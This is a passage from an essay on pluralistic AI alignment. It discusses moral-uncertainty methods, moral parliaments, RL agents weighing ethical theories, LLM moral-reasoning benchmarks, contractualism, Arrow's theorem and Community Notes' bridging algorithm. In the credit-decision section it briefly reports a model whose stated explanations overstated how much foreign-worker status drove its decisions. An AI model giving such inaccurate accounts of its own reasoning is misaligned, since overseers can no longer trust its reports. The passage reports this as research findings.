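We could set the exchange rate between two theories using a case on which they agree. MacAskill and colleagues try this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both theories count saving two similar people as twice as good as saving one. Suppose the utilitarian values a life at its length in years, the prioritarian values it at the square root of that length, and a drug gives people nine more years. For a 16-year-old, the gain is $25 - 16 = 9$ points for the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25} - \sqrt{16} = 1$ for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point is worth 9 utilitarian points. For a 64-year-old, the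 prioritarian gain is $\sqrt{73} - \sqrt{64} \approx 0.54$, so one prioritarian point is worth about 17 utilitarian points. The exchange rate depends on which pair of similar patients we pick, and neither theory gives a reason to choose one pair over another.

MacAskill and colleagues think that many theories can be compared in other ways. For those that can't, they recommend *variance normalisation*. This subtracts a theory's average score $\mu_i$ from each of its scores and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how spread out the scores are:

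$$z_i(a) = \frac{W_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Multiplying a theory's scores by 100 also multiplies $\sigma_i$ by 100, so the unit no longer matters. The aim is to give equally credible theories equal influence, not to find a true exchange rate between their units.

Ted Lockhart earlier proposed giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. This favours theories that put every act at one extreme or the other. For example, Sophie might have 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lies, and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If we apply Lockhart's rule across all possible decisions, lying to a murderer to save her family counts as equally bad as that outcome, so the theory with 1% credence determines what she should do. Equalising the variance of the theories instead reduces this advantage.

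In the example with acts A and B, theory 1's normalised scores are 1 for A and −1 for B, and theory 2's are the reverse. A therefore wins by 0.4 to −0.4. But with only two options, every theory that ranks one above the other gives them scores of 1 and −1, however much is at stake, so the option favoured by the theories with more total credence always wins.

The result changes if the agent can also do C, which scores 0 on both theories. C is worse than B on theory 1 and no better on theory 2, so the agent has no reason to choose it.

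| | Theory 1, normalised | Theory 2, normalised | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0.93 | −1.41 | 0.22 |
| Act B | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Act C | −1.39 | 0.71 | −0.76 |

Now B wins. Comparing A and B with C shows that the gap between them is small on theory 1, which is useful to know, but it is strange for a useless option to decide between two others. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Calculating the average and spread over every conceivable option would avoid it, but nobody could do that, so they tentatively prefer to use only the available options.

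Theories that treat some acts as infinitely wrong pose another difficulty. If Doug has even 1% credence that lying is infinitely wrong, the expected choiceworthiness of a lie that saves lives is minus infinity. He should also have some credence that failing to save those lives is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation gives no answer. MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny chances of infinite outcomes cause the same trouble when the uncertainty is about facts. They also suggest treating such theories as rankings without scores and combining them by Borda count.

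### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), working with Ord, suggested imagining the theories as parties in a parliament, a metaphor he called only roughly right. In Newberry and Ord's more definite version, each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain, for example by trading votes or proposing new options, and then vote. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, a procedure called *proportional chances voting*.

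Suppose that 70 delegates represent theory 1 and 30 represent theory 2. If A and B are the only options and there is nothing else to trade, the 70 vote for A and the 30 for B. The lottery then picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, which is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 = 9.4$ on theory 1 and $0.7 \times (-100) = -70$ on theory 2. If a delegate proposes act D, which scores 9.8 on theory 1 and −10 on theory 2, both sides prefer it to the lottery and can agree on it, whereas under majority rule the 70 would have chosen A.

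The bargain does not require comparing a point on one theory's scale with a point on the other's. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would also select D if theory 2's scores were divided by any number between about 2.4 and 193, but someone would have to choose that number.

A real lottery could sometimes pick an option with very little support. Newberry and Ord therefore suppose that the delegates bargain believing there will be a lottery, but the agent then does whatever got the most votes. This keeps the delegates' incentive to compromise while avoiding that risk.

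The procedure protects small minorities from a dominant majority, since even a few votes affect the lottery. It also limits fanaticism, because a theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, not on how extreme its scores are. Dividing utilitarianism into ten versions makes no difference, because the 90 delegates still vote the same way.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the approach with Kira, who is choosing dinner.

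| Kira's credence | View | Permitted dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only human welfare counts | Pork pie |
| 30% | Pigs count too, but clams don't | Linguine with clams |
| 10% | All animals count | Lentil curry |
| 20% | Eating pork is forbidden | Linguine or curry |

Her favourite theory recommends the pie, and the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry because no delegate would strongly object to it. The example has no scores, so this verdict depends on a plausible guess about how the delegates would bargain.

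Majorities in the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as can happen in any vote over three or more options. Deciding one question at a time can also lead to a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. A single session covering all of life's decisions would avoid the second problem, but Newberry and Ord concede that it would be intractably complex.

### Trolley problems for trained agents

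Ecoffet and Lehman built agents that act on several ethical theories in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with one set of scores for utilitarianism, which counts all harm, and another for deontology, which here counts only harm the agent causes. The agents acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one person.

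They tested two rules. Under *Nash voting*, a separate program for each theory has a fixed number of votes to cast for or against actions, and the system multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. Each program learns to vote in whatever way gets the best results by its own theory. *Variance voting* prevents tactical voting, because the system calculates each theory's scores for the available actions and normalises them.

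In the basic problem, the agent could divert the trolley from $X$ people to one. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won whatever the value of $X$, because both programs did best by spending their whole budget. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, the programs sometimes saved votes for it, and the result began to depend on the stakes. Under variance voting, the result depended on the stakes even with one trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance over all the situations an agent encountered, so a case with unusually many people on the track still had more influence than one with few.

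In a harder version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, do nothing, or compromise by switching the trolley to a track with two people on it.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never produced the compromise of switching, because whichever theory had slightly more credence got its first choice. Variance voting often produced that compromise. For example, with ten people on the track, equal credences and normalisation on this case alone, switching scores 0.49 under variance voting, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27.

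Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the basic problem. The action scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, so it was never the best choice under either theory. But it greatly increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, which made the difference between one death and ten small by comparison. If we again normalise on a single case with ten people on the track, the trolley is diverted only when credence in utilitarianism exceeds 50% without the doomsday option, or 77% with it. In the experiment, agents in many cases stopped diverting the trolley. Nash voting did not have this problem.

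A theorem by Kenneth Arrow limits how far anyone can improve on these rules. A rule is Pareto efficient if it never chooses an option when every theory prefers another. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if adding an option doesn't change the choice between the existing ones. Both properties are desirable, but Arrow proved that any voting rule that has both and doesn't use chance must let one voter dictate the result. Variance voting is Pareto efficient but violates independence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence but isn't Pareto efficient, though they have not proved it.

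These agents are now of historical interest. Their designers set the credences and wrote every score by hand, so the experiments tested rules for weighing theories rather than moral understanding. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) later proposed combining several models, each based on an ethical theory, and also drew on expected choiceworthiness. Unlike the earlier agents, a language model can discuss a dilemma that nobody has scored.

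### Language models on moral dilemmas

Language models give some of the same answers to the trolley problem as people do. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven of eight models would divert the trolley, and only Gemini would push a person in front of it. Mistral declined to choose in either case. Philosophers have discussed these cases for decades, so the models may have been repeating familiar answers.

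For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 less familiar dilemmas and graded models' reasoning on 500 of them. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, such as whether an answer considers a particular person's interests. A language model judged whether each answer met each criterion. To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, the researchers had experts write essays on opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The best essays averaged 0.53 for one set of conclusions and 0.55 for the other, not a significant difference.

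The models' written reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about connecting considerations and trading them off. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, which doesn't match its results for individual models.) The lower figure is limited evidence that the models weigh considerations poorly, because the expert essays also scored far below the maximum of 1. For closed models, the researchers usually had only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out steps.

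Chiu and colleagues also asked models to reason within one theory at a time. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. This tests steerable pluralism, but a model could argue well for each theory and still have no sensible way to decide between them.

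Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the benchmark underrates models. They asked models to write their own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. The lists from three leading models captured 84% to 89% of what the philosophers' lists contained. Zhu and Lazar also argue that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

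The reply shows that models can identify the relevant considerations, but it is weaker evidence that they weigh them well. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the philosophers' points. On the rewritten criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, compared with 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. A test on which such different models score about the same may be too easy to detect differences in reasoning. Zhu and Lazar accept that the test can't show whether a model's recommendation follows from its analysis.

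Training on moral argument has had mixed results. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) drew 185 candidate dilemmas, each a conflict between duties, from four classic books. It kept the 156 in which a logic program confirmed that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. It then trained a model to argue about each one from five ethical frameworks. According to its title, this kind of training makes models "decisive but pliable". Pliability is a serious fault in a model that has to weigh ethical theories, because its verdict may depend on who argued with it last.

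### Theories and the people who hold them

An agent that weights ethical theories by credence may give little weight to a view that many people hold. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to set priorities, and the system's designers have 1% credence in a view that a third of the patients hold. That view would count for almost nothing, however carefully the system weighed its theories. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could set credences by surveying the people affected. The credences would then measure how many people hold each theory rather than how likely it is to be true.

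MacAskill and colleagues recognise this difference between theories and people, writing that "one cannot be unfair to a theory". They use it to defend their voting rules, because a theory cannot lie about its ranking to gain an advantage. For the same reason, deceiving the moral parliament's imaginary delegates about the lottery is harmless, though deceiving real representatives would be seriously wrong.

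A defender of moral uncertainty can reply that the method only tells an agent what to do about its own doubts. The agent could also have some credence in a theory that requires it to respect other people's disagreement. But that respect would then count only in proportion to the agent's credence, and many people think they are owed respect regardless of what an AI system believes.

Contractualists start from the people instead. On their view, the right principles are those that the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that this avoids domination, in which one party imposes its values on the rest. One of their formulas for the ideal agreement picks the arrangement $x$ with the highest product of gains:

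$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much person $i$ gains from $x$ compared with having no agreement. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first has the higher total (11 versus 9), but the second has the higher product (20 versus 10). Multiplying the second person's gains by 100 would reverse the order of the totals but not of the products, so this formula doesn't require an exchange rate between people's gains.

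Real negotiations take time, so Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI system should often use a quicker approximation, such as simulating the bargain or following a rule that past bargains have produced. It would score each method by the expected product of the parties' gains minus a penalty for the resources the method uses, and choose the one with the highest score. This brings back the scale problem, because multiplying one person's gains by 100 makes the product 100 times larger but leaves the penalty unchanged. The choice of unit can therefore determine whether a full simulation seems worthwhile.

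Simulated bargaining also depends on predicting what people would accept, and digital twins have predicted poorly on new questions. Actual bargaining doesn't need these predictions, but it favours people who can more easily walk away. Neither kind of bargaining helps those who cannot bargain, such as the pigs in Kira's decision, unless someone represents them. An agent acting under moral uncertainty gives the pigs some weight as long as it has some credence in a theory on which they matter.

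### Values without a scale

Some value pluralists would reject the scores, because normalising two theories still assumes that each can measure how much better one act is than another. If a theory only ranks acts, the agent can use a Borda count, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend. A theory may also leave some pairs unranked, for instance by holding that a career as an excellent clarinettist is not better than, worse than or equal to one as an excellent philosopher.

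MacAskill and colleagues consider filling these gaps in every consistent way and calling one act better than another only if it ranks higher each time. This works when a theory has few gaps. But suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a theory on which one person's well-being can never be compared with another's. On that theory, saving a hundred lives cannot be compared with preventing a different person's headache. One way of filling the gap makes preventing the headache a trillion times more important, which is enough to outweigh the 99.99% credence in utilitarianism, so the method cannot call either act better.

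MacAskill and colleagues normalise each filled-in version of the theory by its variance, which prevents such enormous numbers. The agent then saves the hundred lives, which is the right answer, but the method assigns numbers where, according to the theory, none exist. MacAskill and colleagues can reply that the numbers are only a way of reaching a decision and don't describe how the values compare. A pluralist may accept that reply in the case of the headache but still object when the choice is between liberty and equality.

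Contractualism partly avoids this problem, because parties to an agreement don't need a common scale. Levine and colleagues say that much of their account could work without comparing benefits between people or even putting numbers on well-being, though the product formula needs numbers. Each party still has to judge whether the agreement is better than no agreement, which may be impossible for someone whose own values conflict.

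An agent could also decline to choose, or toss a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models and people dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, with a coin toss as an option. The models expressed indecision significantly less often than people did. A hospital that relied on a model could therefore treat a case as settled when people would be undecided.

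## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ in what they represent, where that information comes from, what researchers checked it against, and how the system produces a single output.

| Case | Unit | Source of information | Checked against | Weighing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | Rater | Past ratings | The same people's other ratings | Median of many juries' average scores |
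| Value Kaleidoscope, moral graph | Value | GPT-4's lists; interviews | People's approval of the lists and cards | Weighted sum; PageRank on votes about wisdom |
| Opinion surveys | Population | Polls | Other poll questions | None |
| Preference training | Preference | Choices between answers | Other choices, some of them simulated | In effect a Borda count; max-min in one version |
| Chatbots on contested questions | Viewpoint | Training text | Participants' ratings of how well an answer represents them | None |
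| Habermas Machine | Group | Written opinions and critiques | Members' rankings and votes | Schulze method |
| AI delegates | Individual | Interviews and survey answers | The person's own answers; satisfaction | A model's compromise, or the Schulze method |
| Moral uncertainty | Ethical theory | Designers' scores and credences | Worked dilemmas | Expected choiceworthiness, bargaining or voting |

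In seven of the eight cases, researchers could compare the system with something people said or chose. The exception is the agent with several ethical theories, because no survey could show that its designers had scored utilitarianism wrongly. Parts of the work on preference training and delegates use simulated people in place of real ones, and Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating an invented persona as equivalent to a measured population.

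Surveys and chatbots can include several views in their output, so they don't need a rule for weighing them. The other systems do, and the choice of rule can change the result completely.

### One group, several winners

Suppose ten residents score three plans for a shared courtyard from 0 to 10. Plan A is parking, B is a garden and C is a playground.

| | A (parking) | B (garden) | C (playground) |
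|---|---|---|---|
| Four residents | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Three residents | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Three residents | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| *First choices* | **4** | 3 | 3 |
| *Mean score* | 4.0 | 5.2 | **6.4** |
| *Borda points* | 8 | 9 | **13** |
| *Lowest score* | 0 | **4** | 2 |

Parking has the most first choices, but six of the ten residents give it 0, and it would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other plans by 6 to 4. The playground has the highest mean score and the most Borda points. It also beats each rival head to head, so it would win under the Schulze method too. The garden wins under the max-min rule because nobody scores it below 4, although seven people score it exactly 4.

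In the family of rules that runs from the mean to max-min, the playground wins for $p$ from 1 down to about −0.45, and the garden wins below that.

Which rule is fair depends on what the residents think they owe one another. If the three people who give the playground a 2 simply dislike noise, the large benefit to the other seven seems a good reason to build it. The garden looks fairer if those three are night-shift nurses who would lose sleep. A resident who thinks the largest group should get its way could still defend parking. These are moral positions, and choosing a rule for convenience still means adopting one of them.

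### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Designing a better voting rule cannot remove this choice. Arrow's theorem covers rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. If such a rule works for any combination of rankings, puts X above Y whenever everyone does, and orders X and Y using only people's rankings of those two, it always copies one particular person's ranking. The theorem also limits the rules for agents with several ethical theories.

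Counting first choices breaks the last of these conditions. Parking leads when all three plans are available, but if the losing garden plan is withdrawn, its three supporters switch to the playground, which then beats parking by 6 to 4. Deciding each pair of options by majority vote avoids this problem, but the majorities can form a cycle and produce no ranking.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The theorem applies to rankings, so one way is to use scores instead, as the mean and max-min do. Dropping the garden changes nobody's score for the other two plans, so the playground stays ahead of parking under both rules. However, both rules need scores that can be compared between people.

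Real opinions may also have more structure than Arrow allowed for. For example, the plans might lie on a line, with parking at one end, the playground in the middle and the garden at the other end. If every resident likes a plan less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The theorem also doesn't apply to a group that needs no single ranking, such as one that accepts a slate of statements. It therefore does not show that all voting rules are equally bad, or that machines cannot weigh human views sensibly.

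### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging is a weighing rule that favours options with support from people who usually disagree. Unlike the rules above, it needs a record of past disagreements. In a simplified version, the residents could average each plan's scores on each side of their usual divide and judge the plan by the lower average. If the four who want parking usually oppose the other six, the playground wins with averages of 7 and 6. If instead the three who want the garden usually oppose the other seven, the same scores give the playground averages of 2 and 8.3, so the garden wins with 8 and 4.

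The largest system that uses bridging is Community Notes, on the social network X. Users write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta has a similar programme, and Meta's *Community Notes* states the principle that people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful.

X's basic model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

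$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single line of opinion. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The system infers the line and every position on it from the ratings alone, by placing people who rate notes alike close together. To appear under a post, a note needs $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

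Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous ($i_u = 0$), and each rater is at +1 or −1 on the line. Nine raters at +1 call a note helpful and one at −1 calls it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings with $i_n = 0.3$ and $f_n = 0.5$, so X doesn't show the note, despite its average rating of 0.9. Another note has an average rating of 0.7 among raters on each side, which the model fits with $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0$, so X shows it.

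This example leaves out a penalty that pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If $\bar{r}$ is the score the note would eventually reach and $k$ is its number of ratings, then

$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

A note heading for a score of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and one heading for 0.45 needs 72.

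### Notes that never appear

When a note does appear, people share the post much less. *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, from the University of Giessen, reports a 61.2% reduction in later spread. But many notes arrive after most of the sharing is over. The preprint *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that notes cut reposts by 46.1% once attached but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life.

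Most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined all the notes X had released by March 2025. X showed 11.97% of those that marked a post as misleading. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85.22% remained undecided. In all four elections studied, notes about the election appeared less often than other notes from the same period. In the 2024 US presidential race, 6.9% of them appeared, compared with 14.7% of all notes. Notes about scams and impersonation appeared 39% of the time.

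Some hidden notes are not especially controversial. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met all the basic model's conditions except the score of 0.40. About a third of these were rated well enough but by too few people. He proposes also publishing any note with stronger evidence than at least five earlier published notes, measured on eight counts such as support from each side. On past data, this would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. Randomly selected raters found the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had chosen. The change would make it harder for a single hostile account to suppress a note, but easier for five accounts working together to promote one.

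Other notes stay hidden because of real disagreement, even when the facts are clear. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. A one-minute delay in a data feed had caused the false impression. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, but X showed none of them, though most had plenty of ratings. DiResta concludes that bridging may measure only whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note, not whether the claim is true.

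Using a single line of opinion also has a drawback, because it can miss other divisions among raters. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted X's basic model with more than one line. A second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third hardly helped. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, although they had no direct measure of trust. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

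This does not prove that X wrongly hid those notes. Their general helpfulness scores were also lower, and adding a second line to the current rule would not get them published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's single line matches the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied, though these countries could also have a second divide. But a country's main divide on X may not be its most dangerous one. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that where ethnicity, religion, language and caste all shape conflict, majority groups could agree on a note that harms a minority.

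The ratings may also be less independent than they look. Raters can lose standing by disagreeing with the eventual consensus, and Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues argue in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) that this pushes people with minority views towards the majority. A system that learns perspectives from such ratings would then underestimate how many people dissent.

### Describing opinion and acting on it

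X's decision to hide disputed notes is separate from how it measures the dispute. With the same ratings and formula, it could show the Los Angeles notes and label them as disputed. Hiding the notes left the false posts uncorrected, which helped the people spreading those posts.

Jury learning also separates the predictions from the decision, because the moderator chooses the makeup of the jury. In ordinary preference training, the developer may never have chosen a rule for weighing conflicting preferences, because the reward formula already contains one.

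*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats such choices as matters of governance. LaCroix thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", and he counts the people it affects as well as the company that owns it. This suggests when and how to adopt a rule, though it offers little guidance on which one. If the residents wait until the scores are in, those who want parking will propose counting first choices and those who want the garden will propose max-min. They are more likely to agree on a rule beforehand, when nobody knows who will benefit.

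### Right answers and right reasons

A system may also match people's judgments without giving the same weight to the same considerations. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured this for organisations instead of individuals. They took 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial and had a model code 45 features of each case, such as long delays or problems with legal counsel. A regression estimated how much weight each feature carried in the court's decisions, and another did the same for the decisions of each language model. They compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity:

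$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{court}} \cdot \beta_{\text{model}}}{\lVert \beta_{\text{court}} \rVert \, \lVert \beta_{\text{model}} \rVert}$$

If there were only two features, and the court weighted them 3 and 1 while a model weighted them 1 and 3, the similarity would be $(3 + 3)/10 = 0.6$. The similarity is 1 for identical priorities and −1 for opposite ones.

The ten models' similarity to the court's weights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Describing the court's priorities in the prompt greatly increased similarity for some of the lowest-scoring models, including a 0.91 increase for GPT-5.4-nano. Across models and prompts, similarity correlated strongly with accuracy ($r = 0.85$). So in this setting, the models that reached the court's answers mostly did so using priorities similar to the court's.

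Weller and Barkett's second test used old German credit decisions. Five models agreed with the bank's classification 44% to 54% of the time, on a sample where refusing every applicant would have scored 50%. Weller and Barkett argue that models with similar accuracy can follow very different policies, as they did here. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. But none of the models was accurate, so this is weak evidence that models reach right answers for wrong reasons.

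The credit test is more informative about whether a model's explanations are reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but its decisions depended on that status much less than the labels suggest. Researchers who want to know how a model weighs a perspective therefore need to examine its decisions as well as its explanations.

Researchers could run the same test on jury learning by estimating how much each rater objects to slurs, sarcasm or attacks on religion and checking whether the predicted ratings follow the same pattern. Even a perfect match wouldn't show why raters object, because they can object equally strongly to the same things for different reasons.

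### A floor beneath pluralism

The bank's past decisions gave some weight to sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. When Weller and Barkett described the bank's policy to the models, the models relied more on legitimate signs of risk, such as the state of an applicant's bank account, but not on those personal characteristics. Copying the bank's decisions faithfully would have been worse in this respect, so someone has to decide which perspectives a system should not reproduce.

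Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue for a fixed floor beneath pluralism. AI systems should be competent, and should pursue competence only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. By lawful they mean respecting predictable rules that apply to everyone, not obeying every statute. They divide pluralism into three tiers:

- A system should adapt freely to local language, manners and conventions.
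- It should also respect differences such as individualism against collectivism, where no outside evidence makes one side correct and neither side requires breaching the floor.
- It should not adopt values that breach the floor, even if most people in a place hold them.

Their case rests partly on raters' tendency to reward agreement over correction, and partly on what large populations believe. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think raising a child requires physical punishment. They argue that a model that faithfully represented these views would help preserve these practices.

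Critics can reply that the floor is itself a product of one culture, or that a company has no democratic mandate to impose it. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from within a tradition, but answer that each standard can be tested by something other than popularity, since claims can be checked against the facts and advice can be judged by its results. On democracy, majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and preference training gives a say only to the raters a company happened to hire.

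The reply works well for accuracy. A system with such a floor would correct the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count no matter how many raters objected. The floor helps much less with some of Kazeev and Phan's examples. Hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a parent who approves of it need not be lying or mistaken about any fact. Evidence that this harms children counts heavily against it only if we agree that the child's welfare matters more than obedience or tradition. Kazeev and Phan classify the choice between contested goals as a legitimate trade-off. To exclude the parent's view, they need a moral standard, such as children's rights, which is not among their four.

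The two sides are also closer than the title suggests. Sorensen and colleagues' account of the Overton window already leaves out unreasonable answers, so the dispute is over where the limits should be and who should set them. Trust is a practical consideration in that dispute. According to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, people across the political spectrum trust Community Notes, apparently in part because ordinary users write the notes in the open. A company that overruled raters to improve accuracy would correct more falsehoods, but might lose the trust of some of the readers who most need the correction.

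### Predicting people and understanding what they need

Most of the progress in the eight cases is in prediction. Jury learning, survey models and digital twins succeed when they match an answer that someone gave, and a model can do this without representing what the person needs. The same is true of reward models, as the chatbot and Pell Grant example shows.

Three cases come somewhat closer. The moral graph drew partly on people who had faced the decision in question, and OvertonBench let the holders of a view judge whether an answer represented it. The Habermas Machine has the strongest evidence, because members' objections improved its statements. This shows that it can use a stated concern to produce a statement the person prefers, but not that it would notice a concern nobody had stated.

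People may also approve of advice that doesn't meet their needs. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by whether it helps users achieve their own goals. To test pluralistic systems this way, researchers could ask people with conflicting values what they want from a decision, then have different systems advise them or negotiate for them. Six months later, the researchers would ask what happened and whether the participants still want the same thing. The study could also include the agent with several ethical theories, once it has real people to advise.
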